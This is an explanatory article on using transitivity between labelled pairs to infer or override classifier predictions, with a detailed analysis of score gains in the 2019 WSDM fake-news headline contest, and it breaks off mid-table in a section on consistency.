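# Transitivity between labelled pairs: correcting classifier predictions, and what it shows about benchmark scores

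## Labelled pairs as a graph, and how known labels fix unknown ones

Many tasks in language processing and data management involve comparing two items, for example to decide whether two headlines report the same story, two users have posted the same question, or two shop records describe the same product. To build and test software for these tasks, researchers assemble pair datasets, in which each example consists of two items and a label for the relation between them. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones. It takes each pair by itself and returns an answer such as "match" or "no match".

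The pairs are often not independent, because the same item appears in several of them. If headline A reports the same story as headline B, and B the same story as C, then A and C should match too, so anyone who knows the labels of A–B and B–C can infer the label of A–C without reading the headlines. Competitors in machine-learning contests have used such chains to override their own classifiers on test data. Some people consider this sound inference that any sensible system should make, while others consider it leakage, meaning that the model receives information about the test labels during evaluation that it would not have in real use. Much of the disagreement over what the resulting scores are worth is about facts, namely how much of a score can come from the structure of the pairs alone, whether relations like "same story" hold along a chain, and whether items would overlap in the same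 way in real use.

### Six headlines and their graph

Suppose a dataset contains six headlines, all invented here:

- A: "Garlic water cures mayor's flu overnight"
- B: "Mayor beats flu in one night with garlic water"
- C: "Garlic drink at bedtime, and the mayor wakes up well"
- D: "City's last cinema to close in March"
- E: "Final curtain for the only film theatre left in town"
- F: "City's last elephant to leave zoo in March"

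An annotator has labelled five pairs. A–B, B–C and D–E are matches (same story), and C–D and E–F are non-matches. The dataset also contains four unlabelled pairs, A–C, B–E, D–F and A–F, whose labels a classifier has to predict.

A graph is a set of points (nodes) with lines (edges) between some of them. The pair graph of a dataset has a node for every item and an edge between any two items that the dataset pairs, whether or not the pair's label is known. Here A, B and C form a triangle, D, E and F form another, and the edges A–F, B–E and C–D connect the two triangles. The dataset contains nine of the fifteen possible pairs, and the other six, such as A–D, are absent.

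Each edge can be marked with its pair's label, plus for a match and minus for a non-match. *Finding Friends and Flipping Frenemies* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2020) builds such a signed graph from Quora Question Pairs, a dataset of question pairs from the site Quora, each labelled as duplicates or not. The dataset suits this method because many of its questions appear in more than one pair.

### The two rules

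What we can infer about one label from another depends on the properties of the relation. A relation is symmetric if it holds from B to A whenever it holds from A to B, as "reports the same story as" does. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds from A to B and from B to C, it also holds from A to C. "Is older than" is transitive but not symmetric. "Resembles" is not transitive, because many small differences can add up to a large one. A relation that is symmetric and transitive, and holds between every item and itself, is an equivalence relation.

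An equivalence relation sorts items into groups, with each item in exactly one group. Two items are related if and only if they are in the same group. Headlines are grouped by story. Chen and colleagues treat paraphrase as an equivalence relation too, grouping questions that have the same meaning.

This is an assumption about the relation, and labels from people or programs may violate it. Even symmetry can fail. If one sentence contradicts another, the second should also contradict the first, but when *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested language models on mathematical sentences in both orders, about a tenth of the contradictions were not symmetric.

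If the relation is an equivalence relation, two rules follow. Wang, Li and colleagues (2013) set them out in *Leveraging Transitive Relations for Crowdsourced Joins* for product records that may refer to the same object. They wanted to reduce the number of comparisons that human workers were paid to make.

Under the positive rule, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. In the paper's example, "iPad 2nd Gen" matches "iPad Two", which matches "iPad 2", so "iPad 2nd Gen" matches "iPad 2".

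Under the negative rule, if A matches B and B does not match C, then A does not match C. For example, "iPad Two" matches "iPad 2", and "iPad 2" is a different product from "iPad 3", so "iPad Two" does not match "iPad 3".

The negative rule follows from the positive rule and symmetry. Suppose A matches B and B does not match C. If A matched C, then B would also match C by the positive rule, because B matches A by symmetry. This contradicts the assumption that B does not match C, so A does not match C.

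There is no third rule for two non-matches, because they don't determine whether the remaining pair matches. D matches neither A nor C, and A and C match because both are about the mayor. D also matches neither A nor F, but A and F don't match, because garlic, cinema and elephant are three separate stories.

*Partitioning signed networks* (Traag, Doreian and Mrvar, 2018) reviews the theory of networks with friendly and hostile links, which began with maxims such as "an enemy of an enemy is a friend". That maxim holds when everyone belongs to one of two camps. With three or more camps, two enemies of the same party may well be enemies of each other. Headlines fall into many camps, so the maxim can't be relied on to infer labels between them.

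In that more general case, the theory defines a set of labels as consistent if the items can be sorted into groups with every match inside a group and every non-match between groups. This is possible if and only if no closed loop of edges contains exactly one non-match. Such a loop is a chain of matches whose two ends are labelled a non-match, which the positive rule forbids. A loop of three non-matches is consistent.

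The rules extend to chains of any length. Wang and colleagues distinguish the cases by the paths between two items, a path being a sequence of labelled edges that leads from one item to the other:

- If some path consists of matches only, the two items match.
- If some path contains exactly one non-match, wherever in the path it stands, the two items do not match.
- If every path contains two or more non-matches, or if there is no path at all, nothing follows.

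The transitive closure of the known labels is the set produced by applying the rules repeatedly, adding the labels that follow each time, until no new ones appear. For the six headlines, five labels grow to twelve. A–C becomes a match. All six pairs between a garlic headline and a cinema headline are non-matches (the annotator had supplied only C–D), and so are both pairs of a cinema headline with the elephant. Only A–F, B–F and C–F remain unknown. Most of the added labels are for pairs that were never in the dataset, and real data can yield many of them. Chen and colleagues obtained more than 114,000 new paraphrase pairs and 137,000 new non-paraphrase pairs from the Quora labels.

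### The deduction algorithm

Checking every path between two items is hopeless in a large graph, since the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of nodes. Wang and colleagues avoid it with a simple observation: matches along a path never change the outcome, only non-matches do. So the program can collapse all items that match into a single cluster and forget the paths inside it. Their paper, which they revised in 2014 to withdraw a claim about the best order for labelling pairs, gives a procedure that amounts to this:

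1. Put each item into a cluster of its own.
2. For every pair with the label "matching", merge the clusters of its two items.
3. For every pair with the label "non-matching", draw an edge between the clusters of its two items.
4. To judge a new pair, look up the clusters of its two items. If they are the same cluster, return "matching". If they are different clusters with an edge between them, return "non-matching". If they are different clusters with no edge, return "undeduced".

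The merging uses a standard data structure called union-find. One member of each cluster is its representative, and each item has a pointer that leads to that representative, directly or through other items. To merge two clusters, the program points one representative to the other. To check whether two items share a cluster, it follows their pointers and sees whether they reach the same representative. Both operations take almost constant time, even with millions of items.

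On the headlines the run is short. The match A–B merges A and B, B–C brings in C, and D–E merges D and E. That leaves three clusters: {A, B, C}, {D, E} and {F}. The non-match C–D draws an edge between the garlic cluster and the cinema cluster, and E–F draws one between the cinema cluster and the elephant. The four unlabelled pairs now take one lookup each:

- A–C: same cluster, so "matching".
- B–E: different clusters with an edge between them, so "non-matching".
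- D–F: different clusters with an edge between them, so "non-matching".
- A–F: different clusters, no edge, so "undeduced".

For A–F, the only labelled path runs through B, C, D and E and crosses two non-matches. A reader can see that a cured mayor and a departing elephant are different stories, but the algorithm uses only identifiers and labels, not the text.

Wang and colleagues' procedure depends on their assumption that every known label is correct. If a second annotator had marked A–C as a non-match, the program would still return "matching" and give no warning of the conflict, because it compares clusters before it looks for edges. Chen and colleagues search for non-matches inside a cluster and treat them as probable labelling mistakes. A false match does more damage than a false non-match. One mistaken match between B and E would merge the clusters for the garlic and cinema stories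 and turn all six pairs between them into matches.

### Three labels instead of two

Some datasets have finer labels. In 2019 the Chinese internet company ByteDance ran a contest at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. WSDM (2019) describes how the company compares each new article with its database of known fake news before publication. Contestants received the title of a known fake, A, and the title of a new article, B. According to a participant's page, *ACM WSDM Cup 2019*, B is "agreed" if it talks about the same fake news as A, "disagreed" if it refutes the fake news in A, and "unrelated" otherwise.

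This task is most similar to natural language inference, in which a system decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) sets out what the labels of P–H and H–Z imply for P–Z, where P, H and Z are sentences. Only two of the nine combinations fix the third label. If P entails H, then P entails Z when H entails Z, and P contradicts Z when H contradicts Z. Another two combinations rule out one label each. If P is neutral towards H, then P cannot contradict Z when H entails Z, and P cannot entail Z when H contradicts Z. The other five combinations leave P–Z entirely open. Together, the rules forbid only six of the 27 ways to label the three pairs.

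Unlike entailment, the relation "talks about the same fake news" seems to hold in both directions. If "agreed" means that two headlines make the same claim, either can replace the other, and the known labels imply more of the unknown ones. The table compares the two readings.

| A–B | B–C | A–C if agreement is one-way entailment | A–C if agreement means "same claim" |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreed | agreed | agreed | agreed |
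| agreed | disagreed | disagreed | disagreed |
| disagreed | agreed | open | disagreed |
| agreed | unrelated | open | unrelated |
| unrelated | agreed | not disagreed | unrelated |
| unrelated | disagreed | not agreed | not agreed |
| disagreed | unrelated | open | not agreed |
| disagreed | disagreed | open | open |
| unrelated | unrelated | open | open |

*Fake News Detection as Natural Language Inference* (Yang, Niven and Kao, 2019) describes a ByteDance contest entry that used the positive rule for "agreed" and the negative rule in the third row: if A disagrees with B, and B agrees with C, then A disagrees with C. The negative rule is invalid if "agreed" means one-way entailment. For example, "The mayor spent all Tuesday in hospital" contradicts "The mayor spent all Tuesday at the races", which entails "The mayor missed Tuesday's council meeting". But the hospital sentence also entails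 that the mayor missed the meeting, so it doesn't contradict it. The rule therefore depends on the assumption that annotators used "agreed" for pairs that make the same claim, where each sentence entails the other.

Two disagreements don't determine the label of the third pair on either reading. In *An extended model of natural logic*, MacCartney and Manning distinguish exact negation, as between "human" and "nonhuman", from mere exclusion, as between "cat" and "dog", where both can be false of the same thing. Two exact negations in a row give equivalence, but two mere exclusions leave nearly every relation possible between the outer terms. They may be equivalent, one may contain the other, they may exclude each other, or they may be independent.

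Refutations of a news story are usually of the looser kind, so two headlines that both refute headline A may contradict or agree with each other. Suppose A is refuted by "The mayor never had the flu", "Antiviral drugs, not garlic, cured the mayor's flu" and "Doctor confirms: the mayor was never ill". The first contradicts the second but agrees with the third.

"Unrelated" is the weakest premise because it covers whatever the other labels leave out. If annotators used it only for headlines on a different subject, more would follow from it. "Disagreed" would then imply a shared subject, so a headline unrelated to A would also be unrelated to every refutation of A. Yang and colleagues did not rely on this assumption about how people applied the label. Long chains also tend to lose information. When MacCartney and Manning joined relations drawn at random from their set of seven, it took on average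 only five joins before nothing was known about how the two ends were related.

### The override

Nothing forces a classifier that judges pairs one at a time to obey any of these rules. Li and colleagues tested a strong model of the time on unlabelled groups of three sentences. In about 46% of the cases where the model predicted that P entails H and that H contradicts Z, it did not predict that P contradicts Z. At least one of the three predictions must then be wrong, but the rule does not identify which.

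Using known labels as premises removes that ambiguity, as long as the labels are right. The override builds the clusters from the known labels, then applies the deduction rules to every pair that needs an answer. It replaces the classifier's prediction when the result is "matching" or "non-matching", and keeps the prediction when the result is "undeduced".

Suppose a classifier that leans heavily on shared words has judged the four unlabelled pairs of headlines:

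| Pair | Classifier's answer | Deduction | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–C | no match | matching | match |
| B–E | no match | non-matching | no match |
| D–F | match | non-matching | no match |
| A–F | no match | undeduced | no match |

The classifier missed A–C because the wording differs, and wrongly matched D–F because "City's last … in March" occurs in both. Overriding corrects these two errors, leaves B–E unchanged, and does not apply to A–F. Accuracy rises from two of four to four of four.

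How much an override changes a score in general is simple arithmetic. Let n be the number of pairs to judge and k the number for which the rules yield a label. Let r be the share of those k labels that are right, and c the classifier's accuracy on the same k pairs. Then

change in accuracy = (k / n) × (r − c).

In the toy example this is 3/4 × (1 − 1/3), or one half. On a more realistic dataset, the rules might reach a tenth of the pairs and be right on 95% of them, compared with 90% for the classifier on the same pairs, a gain of half a percentage point. It is easy to overlook c, but the classifier may already be accurate on the pairs that the rules can reach, and then even very reliable rules add little. Yang and colleagues inferred labels for 6,888 test pairs, kept their ensemble of classifiers for the rest, and gained 0.04 of a percentage point.

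### Training sets, test sets and shared items

In a contest, the known labels come from the training set, the examples from which a classifier learns. The organisers hold back the labels of a separate test set, and a contestant's score is the share of test examples that the system labels correctly. The score matters as an estimate of how well the system would do on new examples, and the estimate is fair only if the test examples relate to the training examples in the same way that future examples will.

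A common way to make training and test sets is to shuffle the data and split it. This works well when the examples are unrelated. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) lists among the common mistakes a split that ignores dependence between examples, such as several recordings of the same speaker, because it makes results look better than performance on unseen data would be. Pairs that share an item are dependent in much the same way. If the five labelled pairs are the training set and the four unlabelled pairs are the test set, all six headlines appear in both sets even though no pair does.

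A random split makes this nearly unavoidable for items that recur. Suppose each pair goes to the test set with probability t, independently of the others. If an item occurs in d pairs and one of them is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the others is in the training set is 1 − t^(d−1). With a fifth of the pairs held out, that chance is 80% for an item with two pairs, 96% for one with three, and 99.8% for one with five. Such items are also overrepresented in the test set. *Exchangeable modelling of relational data* (2017) makes this point about recommender systems, which predict the films that a user will like: if reviews are held out at random, a typical user in the test set has watched more films, and a typical film there is more popular, than in the training set.

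The same reasoning gives the chance that a chain is available. If a test pair A–C forms a triangle with A–B and B–C, the probability that both of those pairs are in the training set is (1 − t)², or 64% when t is a fifth. If A–C is in three such triangles, each with a different third item, the chance that at least one has both its other pairs in the training set is about 95%. Such a triangle determines the label of A–C unless both training pairs are non-matches.

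The same issues arise outside headlines, for example in predicting interactions between drugs. *A Unified View of Relational Deep Learning for Drug Pair Scoring* (2021) distinguishes a random split of the labelled pairs from a split in which no drug in the training set appears in the test set. *Pharmacogenomic Knowledge Graph Augmentation for Graph Neural Network-Based Drug-Drug Interaction Prediction* (2026) used a random split with 61,044 training pairs and 15,262 test pairs, noting that test pairs could then consist of drugs the model had already seen individually. It also ran a second evaluation with a fifth of the drugs held out. A score from a random split reflects performance on new combinations of largely familiar drugs, while a score with drugs held out reflects performance on pairs that include unfamiliar ones. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, concludes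 that no single choice is right and that the split should depend on the purpose of the evaluation.

### Inferring from labels and predicting from the pairing

The method described so far uses the graph to infer the labels of some pairs from those of others. The graph can also help a classifier without any logical inference, and discussions of "graph tricks" in contests tend to conflate the two uses.

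Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, tried to predict the labels of sentence pairs without using the text. They replaced each sentence with an identification number and kept only the list of which numbers were paired. Their basic inputs were three counts for each pair: how often the first sentence occurs in the dataset, how often the second occurs, and how many other sentences are paired with both. In the pair graph, these are the numbers of edges at the two nodes and the number of two-step paths between them. Zhang and colleagues call them leakage features. A more neutral name is pairing features, since they come from the pairing alone, without the text or any label.

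A classifier still needs the training labels to learn how the counts relate to duplication. In the Quora data, two questions that both occur many times tend to be duplicates, while a frequent question paired with a rare one tends not to be. This pattern is selection bias, created by the way pairs were chosen for the dataset rather than by what the questions mean. Two questions drawn at random from a large site are almost never duplicates, so whoever builds a dataset has to pick pairs by some procedure, and that procedure can affect how often each question occurs.

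The headlines happen to contain such a trace in the number of partners that the two headlines in a pair share. Their frequencies are useless because each headline occurs in three pairs. In the training set, the three matches, A–B, B–C and D–E, have one shared partner each, and the non-match C–D has none. Only the non-match E–F breaks the pattern, because both its headlines are paired with D. A classifier trained on these five pairs might well learn to predict "match" whenever there is a shared partner. On the test pairs, it would be right about A–C, B–E and A–F and wrong about D–F.

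The pairing feature gets three out of four right without using any text, and it fails on different pairs from the deduction algorithm. Deduction gets D–F right, because D matches E and E does not match F. It returns nothing for A–F, which the pairing feature gets right even though the known labels don't imply the answer.

The two methods also depend on different things. Label inference needs the labels of other pairs and a transitive relation. If those labels are correct and the relation is transitive, the inferred label is correct, however the dataset was built. Pairing features use no labels, but they depend on how the pairs were chosen. Zhang and colleagues compute them over all pairs at once, including test pairs, so a system that received new pairs one at a time could not calculate them in the same way. If someone paired the same six headlines by a different procedure, the headlines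 would still tell three stories, but shared partners might no longer indicate which headlines tell the same one.

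## The 2019 fake-news headline competition

One of the three leading teams in ByteDance's contest at the WSDM conference measured the effect of the override directly. It scored its classifier on the test set with and without the inferred labels, and also scored the inferred labels alone.

Each pair consisted of a new headline and a known fake one, and the possible answers were "agreed", "disagreed" and "unrelated". According to WSDM (2019), in ByteDance's own process a person checks the articles that the matching identifies as fake before the company withdraws them.

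The headlines were in Mandarin, with machine translations into English. Yang and colleagues got poor results with the translations and used only the originals. In one of their examples of a disagreement, the first headline claims that more than 1,000 foreigners are dissecting children to steal their organs, and the second reports that the rumour about the 1,000 foreigners is back. The example shows why the task is hard, because the headlines have nearly everything in common and the label depends on the word "rumour".

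### The data and the score

A team from the Chinese company Meituan came second. Meituan Technology Team's *Fake News Detection with Multi‑level BERT Fusion at WSDM Cup 2019*, a republished summary of that team's account, reports over 320,000 training pairs and 80,000 test pairs. Zhang and colleagues split the labelled pairs 8:1:1 and had 256,000 in the largest part, which implies 320,000 in all and supports the training figure. Qunar Tech Salon's *Multi‑Level Deep Model Fusion for Fake News Detection Using BERT* repeats the test figure, but it summarises the same team's work, so that figure has weaker support.

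Around 70% of the training pairs are unrelated and fewer than 3% are disagreements, so a program that always answered "unrelated" would be right about 70% of the time. The contest therefore used a weighted accuracy. Each pair has a weight that depends on its true label, and the score is the total weight of the correctly labelled pairs divided by the total weight of all pairs. The table shows the weights that Meituan Technology Team reports, with rough estimates of how much each label contributes if the test set has about the same mix as the training set.

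| True label | Weight | Share of pairs | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| unrelated | 1/16 | 69% | 64.2% |
| agreed | 1/15 | 28.5% | 28.3% |
| disagreed | 1/5 | 2.5% | 7.4% |

A disagreement counts about three times as much as any other pair, but disagreements are so rare that they make up only a small part of the score. The other two weights are almost equal. For most purposes the score behaves like ordinary accuracy, which is what Yang and colleagues call it.

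The top of the ranking was tight. Lam Pham won with 88.287%, the Meituan team had 88.156%, and Yang and colleagues had 88.063%.

### The classifier in the third-placed entry

Yang and colleagues treated the task as natural language inference, with the known fake as the premise and the new headline as the hypothesis. They trained ten neural networks, with four designs and several ways of turning Chinese words or characters into numbers. Splitting Chinese text into words is error-prone, and they expected models with different inputs to make different mistakes. Each network gave a probability for each of the three labels. Two further programs learned to combine the thirty probabilities for each pair into one prediction, an approach called an ensemble.

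They separately trained BERT, a Google language model that has already learned general patterns from a large body of text and needs only some further training for a particular task. BERT alone did almost as well as the ten networks together, and a weighted average of the two did slightly better than either.

The larger improvement came from the next stage. The team ran the combined system on the test pairs and treated its predictions as if they were labels, a technique called pseudo-labelling. It then trained the models further with these pairs included. Some pseudo-labels are wrong, but they let the models adjust to the test headlines without access to the true test labels. One of the networks rose from 85.7% to 87.8% this way. The scores at each stage were:

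| System | Test score |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten networks | 86.741% |
| BERT | 86.689% |
| Ensemble and BERT combined | 86.963% |
| Ensemble after pseudo-labelling | 87.990% |
| BERT after pseudo-labelling | 87.484% |
| Both combined after pseudo-labelling | 88.019% |
| The same, with the override | 88.063% |

Retraining with pseudo-labels raised the combined score by 1.06 percentage points. The override added 0.044 of a point, or about one twenty-fourth as much.

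### The rules on the test pairs

Before using the rules, Yang and colleagues checked them on the training data, where all the labels are known. The positive rule for "agreed" held 99.9% of the time. The negative rule, that a headline that disagrees with B also disagrees with any headline B agrees with, held 99.7% of the time. Both figures are far above the accuracy of any classifier in the contest, so it was reasonable to expect the rules to improve a classifier's predictions.

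Many headlines occurred in both the training and the test set, so the team could apply the rules to test pairs. It applied them recursively, so that each inferred label could serve as a premise for later inferences. This produced labels for 6,888 test pairs, about 8.6% of the total.

The two rules can only give the answers "agreed" and "disagreed", which helps explain why that share looks low for a dataset with so much overlap. About 55,000 of the test pairs were probably unrelated, so any label the rules gave them would be wrong. The rules found the right label for roughly 6,400 of the remaining 25,000 or so, about one in four. A third rule, that A is unrelated to C if A agrees with B and B is unrelated to C, would have made it possible to label unrelated pairs, the largest class. It holds if "agreed" means that two headlines make the same claim, but Yang and colleagues did not use it.

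They also measured the accuracy of the inferred labels alone. Kaggle, the website that hosted the contest, scores late entries without ranking them. The team submitted a late entry that kept the inferred labels for the 6,888 pairs and gave every other test pair a dummy label, so that, according to the team, the scorer counted only the inferred ones. The entry scored 93%, which Yang and colleagues describe as "dramatically higher than any trained classifier in the competition".

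### Why 93% added so little

On 8.6% of the pairs, a rule with 93% accuracy replaced a classifier with 88% accuracy. This should have raised the entry's score by 0.43 of a percentage point to about 88.45%, enough for first place. The actual gain was a tenth as large.

The discrepancy comes from comparing accuracy on two different sets of pairs. The 93% refers to the 6,888 pairs that the rules could reach, while the 88% refers to the whole test set. The two final scores make it possible to work out c, the classifier's accuracy on the same 6,888 pairs. Leaving the class weights aside for the moment, the formula for the override becomes:

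0.044 = 0.0861 × (93 − c)

The difference in the brackets is 0.51 points, so c was about 92.5%. The classifier must have scored about 87.6% on the rest of the test set, since its overall score was 88.019%. The rules therefore applied to pairs that were easier than usual for the classifier.

The rules labelled about 6,406 pairs correctly and the classifier about 6,371, so the override gained a net 35 pairs out of 80,000. The 93% is rounded, and the true value could be up to half a point higher or lower, which would move the estimate for the classifier by the same amount. The half-point difference between the rules and the classifier does not depend on this rounding, because it is calculated from the final scores and the number of pairs reached.

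The classifier was wrong on about 517 of the reached pairs and the rules on about 482, so the override produced a net gain of about 35 correct answers. Depending on how many of these errors fell on the same pairs, it could have made as few as 35 corrections with no new errors, or as many as 517 corrections with 482 new errors. The gain is weaker evidence of a real improvement if the override changed many answers. If corrections and new errors were equally likely, a net gain of 35 would be within the ordinary range of chance (two standard deviations) once more than about 320 answers had changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

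The repository that Lam Pham published for the WSDM contest lists two scores for the winning system, one for the part of the test set that decided the ranking and one for the part whose scores contestants could see during the contest. The two scores differ by 0.088 of a point, twice the gain from the override. Comparing two systems on the same pairs is less noisy than comparing one system across two sets of pairs, but the override's gain is still small. If Yang and colleagues' scores also come from only one part of the test set, the half-point difference would stay about the same, but the count of 35 pairs would be lower.

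We can only infer why the classifier did so well on these pairs. The rules apply to a pair only if its headlines also occur in training pairs, usually ones labelled "agreed", so the classifier was trained on several wordings of the same stories. Headlines joined by a chain of agreements are also likely to resemble each other, which makes them easy to match from the text. Zhang and colleagues found that the labels in this dataset are partly predictable without reading any text, and this may also have helped. Pseudo-labelling could have contributed too, by making the classifier's answers on related test pairs more consistent before the rules were applied. The override might have added more to the earlier system that scored 86.963%, but Yang and colleagues report no such run.

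### What the class weights change

With class weights, the relevant figure is the reached pairs' share of the total weight, which can differ from their share of the total number of pairs. The two shares get closer as the true label is less often "disagreed".

Yang and colleagues don't break the 6,888 pairs down by label, but the possible range is narrow. If the test set has the mix estimated above, it contains about 2,000 disagreements. The table shows how much better the rules must have done than the classifier, on the pairs they reached, to produce the observed gain. The third row uses the proportion of disagreements the team found by applying the rules to the training data, where 19,000 of about 719,000 inferred pairs were disagreements.

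| Assumption about the reached pairs | Their share of the total weight | Lead of the rules over the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No class weights | 8.6% | 0.51 points |
| All are agreements | 8.6% | 0.51 points |
| 2.6% are disagreements, the rest agreements | 9.0% | 0.49 points |
| They include every disagreement in the test set | 13.5% | 0.33 points |

The conclusion holds even under the extreme assumption in the last row. The classifier was within about half a point of the rules on the pairs where they applied.

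The count of 35 pairs is less certain, because the same rise in the score could come from a net gain of 35 agreements or of only 12 disagreements. The score could even rise by that much with fewer correct answers overall. For example, if the override corrected 20 disagreements and introduced errors in 25 agreements, the number of correct answers would drop by five and the score would still rise by 0.043 of a point.

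The weights may also affect the 93%, depending on how the scorer handled the dummy labels. If it skipped those pairs, as the team's description suggests, 93% is the weighted accuracy on the reached pairs and the calculation above is correct. If it counted the dummy labels as errors, the total score would have been only about 8%, and the team would have had to scale it up. Dividing by 8.6%, the unweighted share of pairs, would then overstate the accuracy, because disagreements add extra weight. With the mix in the third row, the real accuracy would be about 89% for the rules and 88.5% for the classifier. The rules would still be half a point ahead, but the reached pairs would be hardly easier than the rest.

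### From 99.9% to 93%

The rules did much worse on the test pairs than the check on the training data had suggested. If they had been right on 99.9% of the 6,888 pairs, the entry would have scored about 88.66%, well ahead of the winner.

The drop has several possible causes, all inferred from the published figures. The simplest is that errors add up when the output of one inference becomes the input of the next. If the errors are independent, this can't be the whole explanation, because a chain with 99.9% reliability per step would take about 70 steps to fall to 93%, and one with 99.7% would take 24.

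However, errors in a graph are not independent. A single training pair wrongly labelled "agreed" can merge two stories, and if these have 20 and 30 headlines, the rule marks all 600 pairs between them as agreeing. Checking the rule against the training data would reveal the problem only if some of those 600 pairs have training labels. If few do, the rule looks almost perfect in training but mislabels the other pairs that appear in the test set. Yang and colleagues do not mention removing conflicting labels before applying the rules.

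The way the chains were counted may also have made the rules look more reliable than they were. If the 99.9% is a share of all the chains in the training data, it mostly reflects large, densely labelled stories. A story with 20 headlines and a label for every pair contains 1,140 triangles, while a story with three headlines contains one. If the positive rule always holds in one such large story but fails in one of ten three-headline stories, it holds in 1,149 of 1,150 triangles, or 99.9%, but in only nine of the ten small stories. The test score counts each pair once, however many chains lead to it, so pairs in small or sparsely labelled stories affect it much more than they affect the 99.9%.

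Alternatively, the labels themselves may differ between the two sets. If annotators worked through the training data one story at a time, or if ByteDance filled in some of the training labels by the same kind of reasoning, that process would have made the labels consistent. A 99.9% success rate would then be weak evidence about pairs that someone judged separately. Random mistakes can't have been common in the training labels, since mistakes in even a few per cent of them would have broken the rules far more often than one time in a thousand, but they could be more common in the test labels.

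Noisy test labels would also explain why the rules and the classifier scored so similarly. If about 7% of the labels on these pairs were wrong or debatable, a perfect rule and a very good classifier would both score about 93% and lose points on the same pairs, leaving the override almost nothing to correct. If merged stories were the explanation, the rules and the classifier would often disagree, because a classifier that uses the headline text would usually detect that two merged stories have different subjects. Counting the pairs on which they disagreed would help to distinguish between these explanations.

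Class weights could also account for part of the drop. The 99.9% and 99.7% are unweighted percentages, while a weighted score counts an error on a disagreement three times as heavily as an error on an agreement. If disagreements were 2.6% of the reached pairs, they would carry about 7.5% of the weight. For the weights to explain the whole drop, the rules would have to mislabel nearly all the disagreements, which is unlikely for a rule that held 99.7% of the time in training.

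### Using the same structure for training

The rules can also produce new training examples. Yang and colleagues left this for future work, but estimated that they could create another 700,000 agreements and 19,000 disagreements, by their count seven times and twice the original numbers.

Those multiples imply roughly 100,000 original agreements and 9,500 original disagreements, in line with the class shares the Meituan team reported. The growth is large because the number of pairs in a story rises with the square of the number of headlines. Fifteen labelled agreements can connect 16 headlines, which form 120 pairs, so the positive rule supplies the other 105 agreements, seven for each original. Real stories vary in size, and a few very large ones could provide most of the 700,000.

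Adding all the new pairs would also distort the training set. The share of agreements would rise from about 30% to about 75%, while most test pairs would still be unrelated. Disagreements, the class with the fewest examples and the highest weight, would still be under 3% of the data. Anyone using the closure for training would probably have to sample it or reweight the classes.

The Meituan team did use such rules for training. According to Meituan Technology Team, if headline A matches both B and C, then B matches C, and a similar rule covers mismatches. Here B and C are each compared with A, whereas Yang and colleagues describe a chain from A through B to C. The Meituan version suits the contest data, in which one known fake can be paired with many new headlines.

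The two versions are equivalent if "agreed" means that two headlines make the same claim, but not if it means one-way entailment. "The mayor spent all Tuesday in hospital" entails both "The mayor missed Tuesday's council meeting" and "The mayor was not at the races on Tuesday", but neither of those entails the other.

The team also doubled its training data by swapping the two headlines in each pair, which assumes that every label is symmetric. This assumption is natural for "unrelated" and plausible for "agreed", but more awkward for "disagreed", which the task description in *ACM WSDM Cup 2019* defines as B refuting the fake news in A. After the swap, the refutation comes first, so the label is still correct only if it means that the two headlines contradict each other.

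A wrong inferred label does less harm in training, where it is one misleading example among hundreds of thousands, than in an override, where it makes the answer for that pair wrong. A classifier trained on the extra pairs can also apply what it has learned to headlines that no chain connects. How much the Meituan team gained from training on these pairs is unknown. Its best single BERT model scored 86.75%, an average of 25 models scored 87.70%, and a more elaborate combination scored 88.156%, but these figures don't isolate the effect of the rules because the team trained its BERT models on the enlarged data.

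Lam Pham's winning entry, listed among WSDM's team reports as *Transferring, Transforming, Ensembling*, combined BERT with decision-tree models and 64 additional features. According to the notes to Pham's code for the WSDM task, some features came from the earlier Kaggle contest on Quora question pairs, where pairing features had been important. The notes don't specify which features Pham reused, but the software list includes a library for analysing graphs, which could compute pairing features, and three libraries for measuring how similar two strings are. The reused features may therefore have described the pair graph, the wording of the headlines, or both.

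## The case for using consistency between labels

If "reports the same story" is an equivalence relation, that property belongs to the task and holds for all headlines, including those outside the training and test sets. A system that judges each pair separately doesn't use this property. The override does, which is the argument for it even though it added less than 0.05 percentage points in ByteDance's contest.

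### A broken rule proves an error

If a classifier answers that A matches B and B matches C, but that A does not match C, at least one of these answers must be wrong. We can tell this without seeing the true labels or even the headlines. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, state the general principle that when a known relation between inputs restricts what the true answers can be, a model whose answers break that restriction is wrong on at least one input. In one of their examples, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup. To be consistent, it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, however good the team really is.

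Even very strong systems produce such conflicts. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human, on positions without pawns. Rotating or mirroring these positions should not change the program's evaluation, but for 0.6% of them it shifted the evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win).

More consistent systems also tend to be more accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) compares a range of forecasting systems and finds that some measures of consistency correlate strongly with how close the systems' probabilities were to the actual outcomes. Forcing one system's answers to agree will not necessarily make them more accurate, though, because a broken rule does not show which answer is wrong.

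If exactly one of the three answers above is wrong, changing it leaves no errors. Changing either of the others leaves two, because the original error remains and the change adds another. If nothing distinguishes the three answers, a repair succeeds one time in three, and the average number of errors rises from one to one and a third.

The override avoids this problem if the training labels it relies on are right, because only the prediction for A–C can be wrong. This is the best argument for the override as contestants used it, and is stronger than the argument for making a classifier's own predictions agree with each other.

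### Weighing the pairs together

When no label is certain, a classifier's probabilities can help decide which label to change. Much of the research on this concerns coreference resolution, the task of deciding which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. Finkel and Manning (2008), in *Enforcing Transitivity in Coreference Resolution*, call a model that treats pairs as independent "degenerate" because it gives some probability to groupings that make no sense.

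Suppose a classifier gives a 90% probability that A matches B, 80% that B matches C, and 40% that A matches C. Multiplying the probabilities as if the three judgements were independent gives the middle column of the table. The last column leaves out the combinations that break transitivity and rescales the rest to add up to 100%.

| Grouping | Product of the probabilities | After excluding the impossible |
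|---|---|---|
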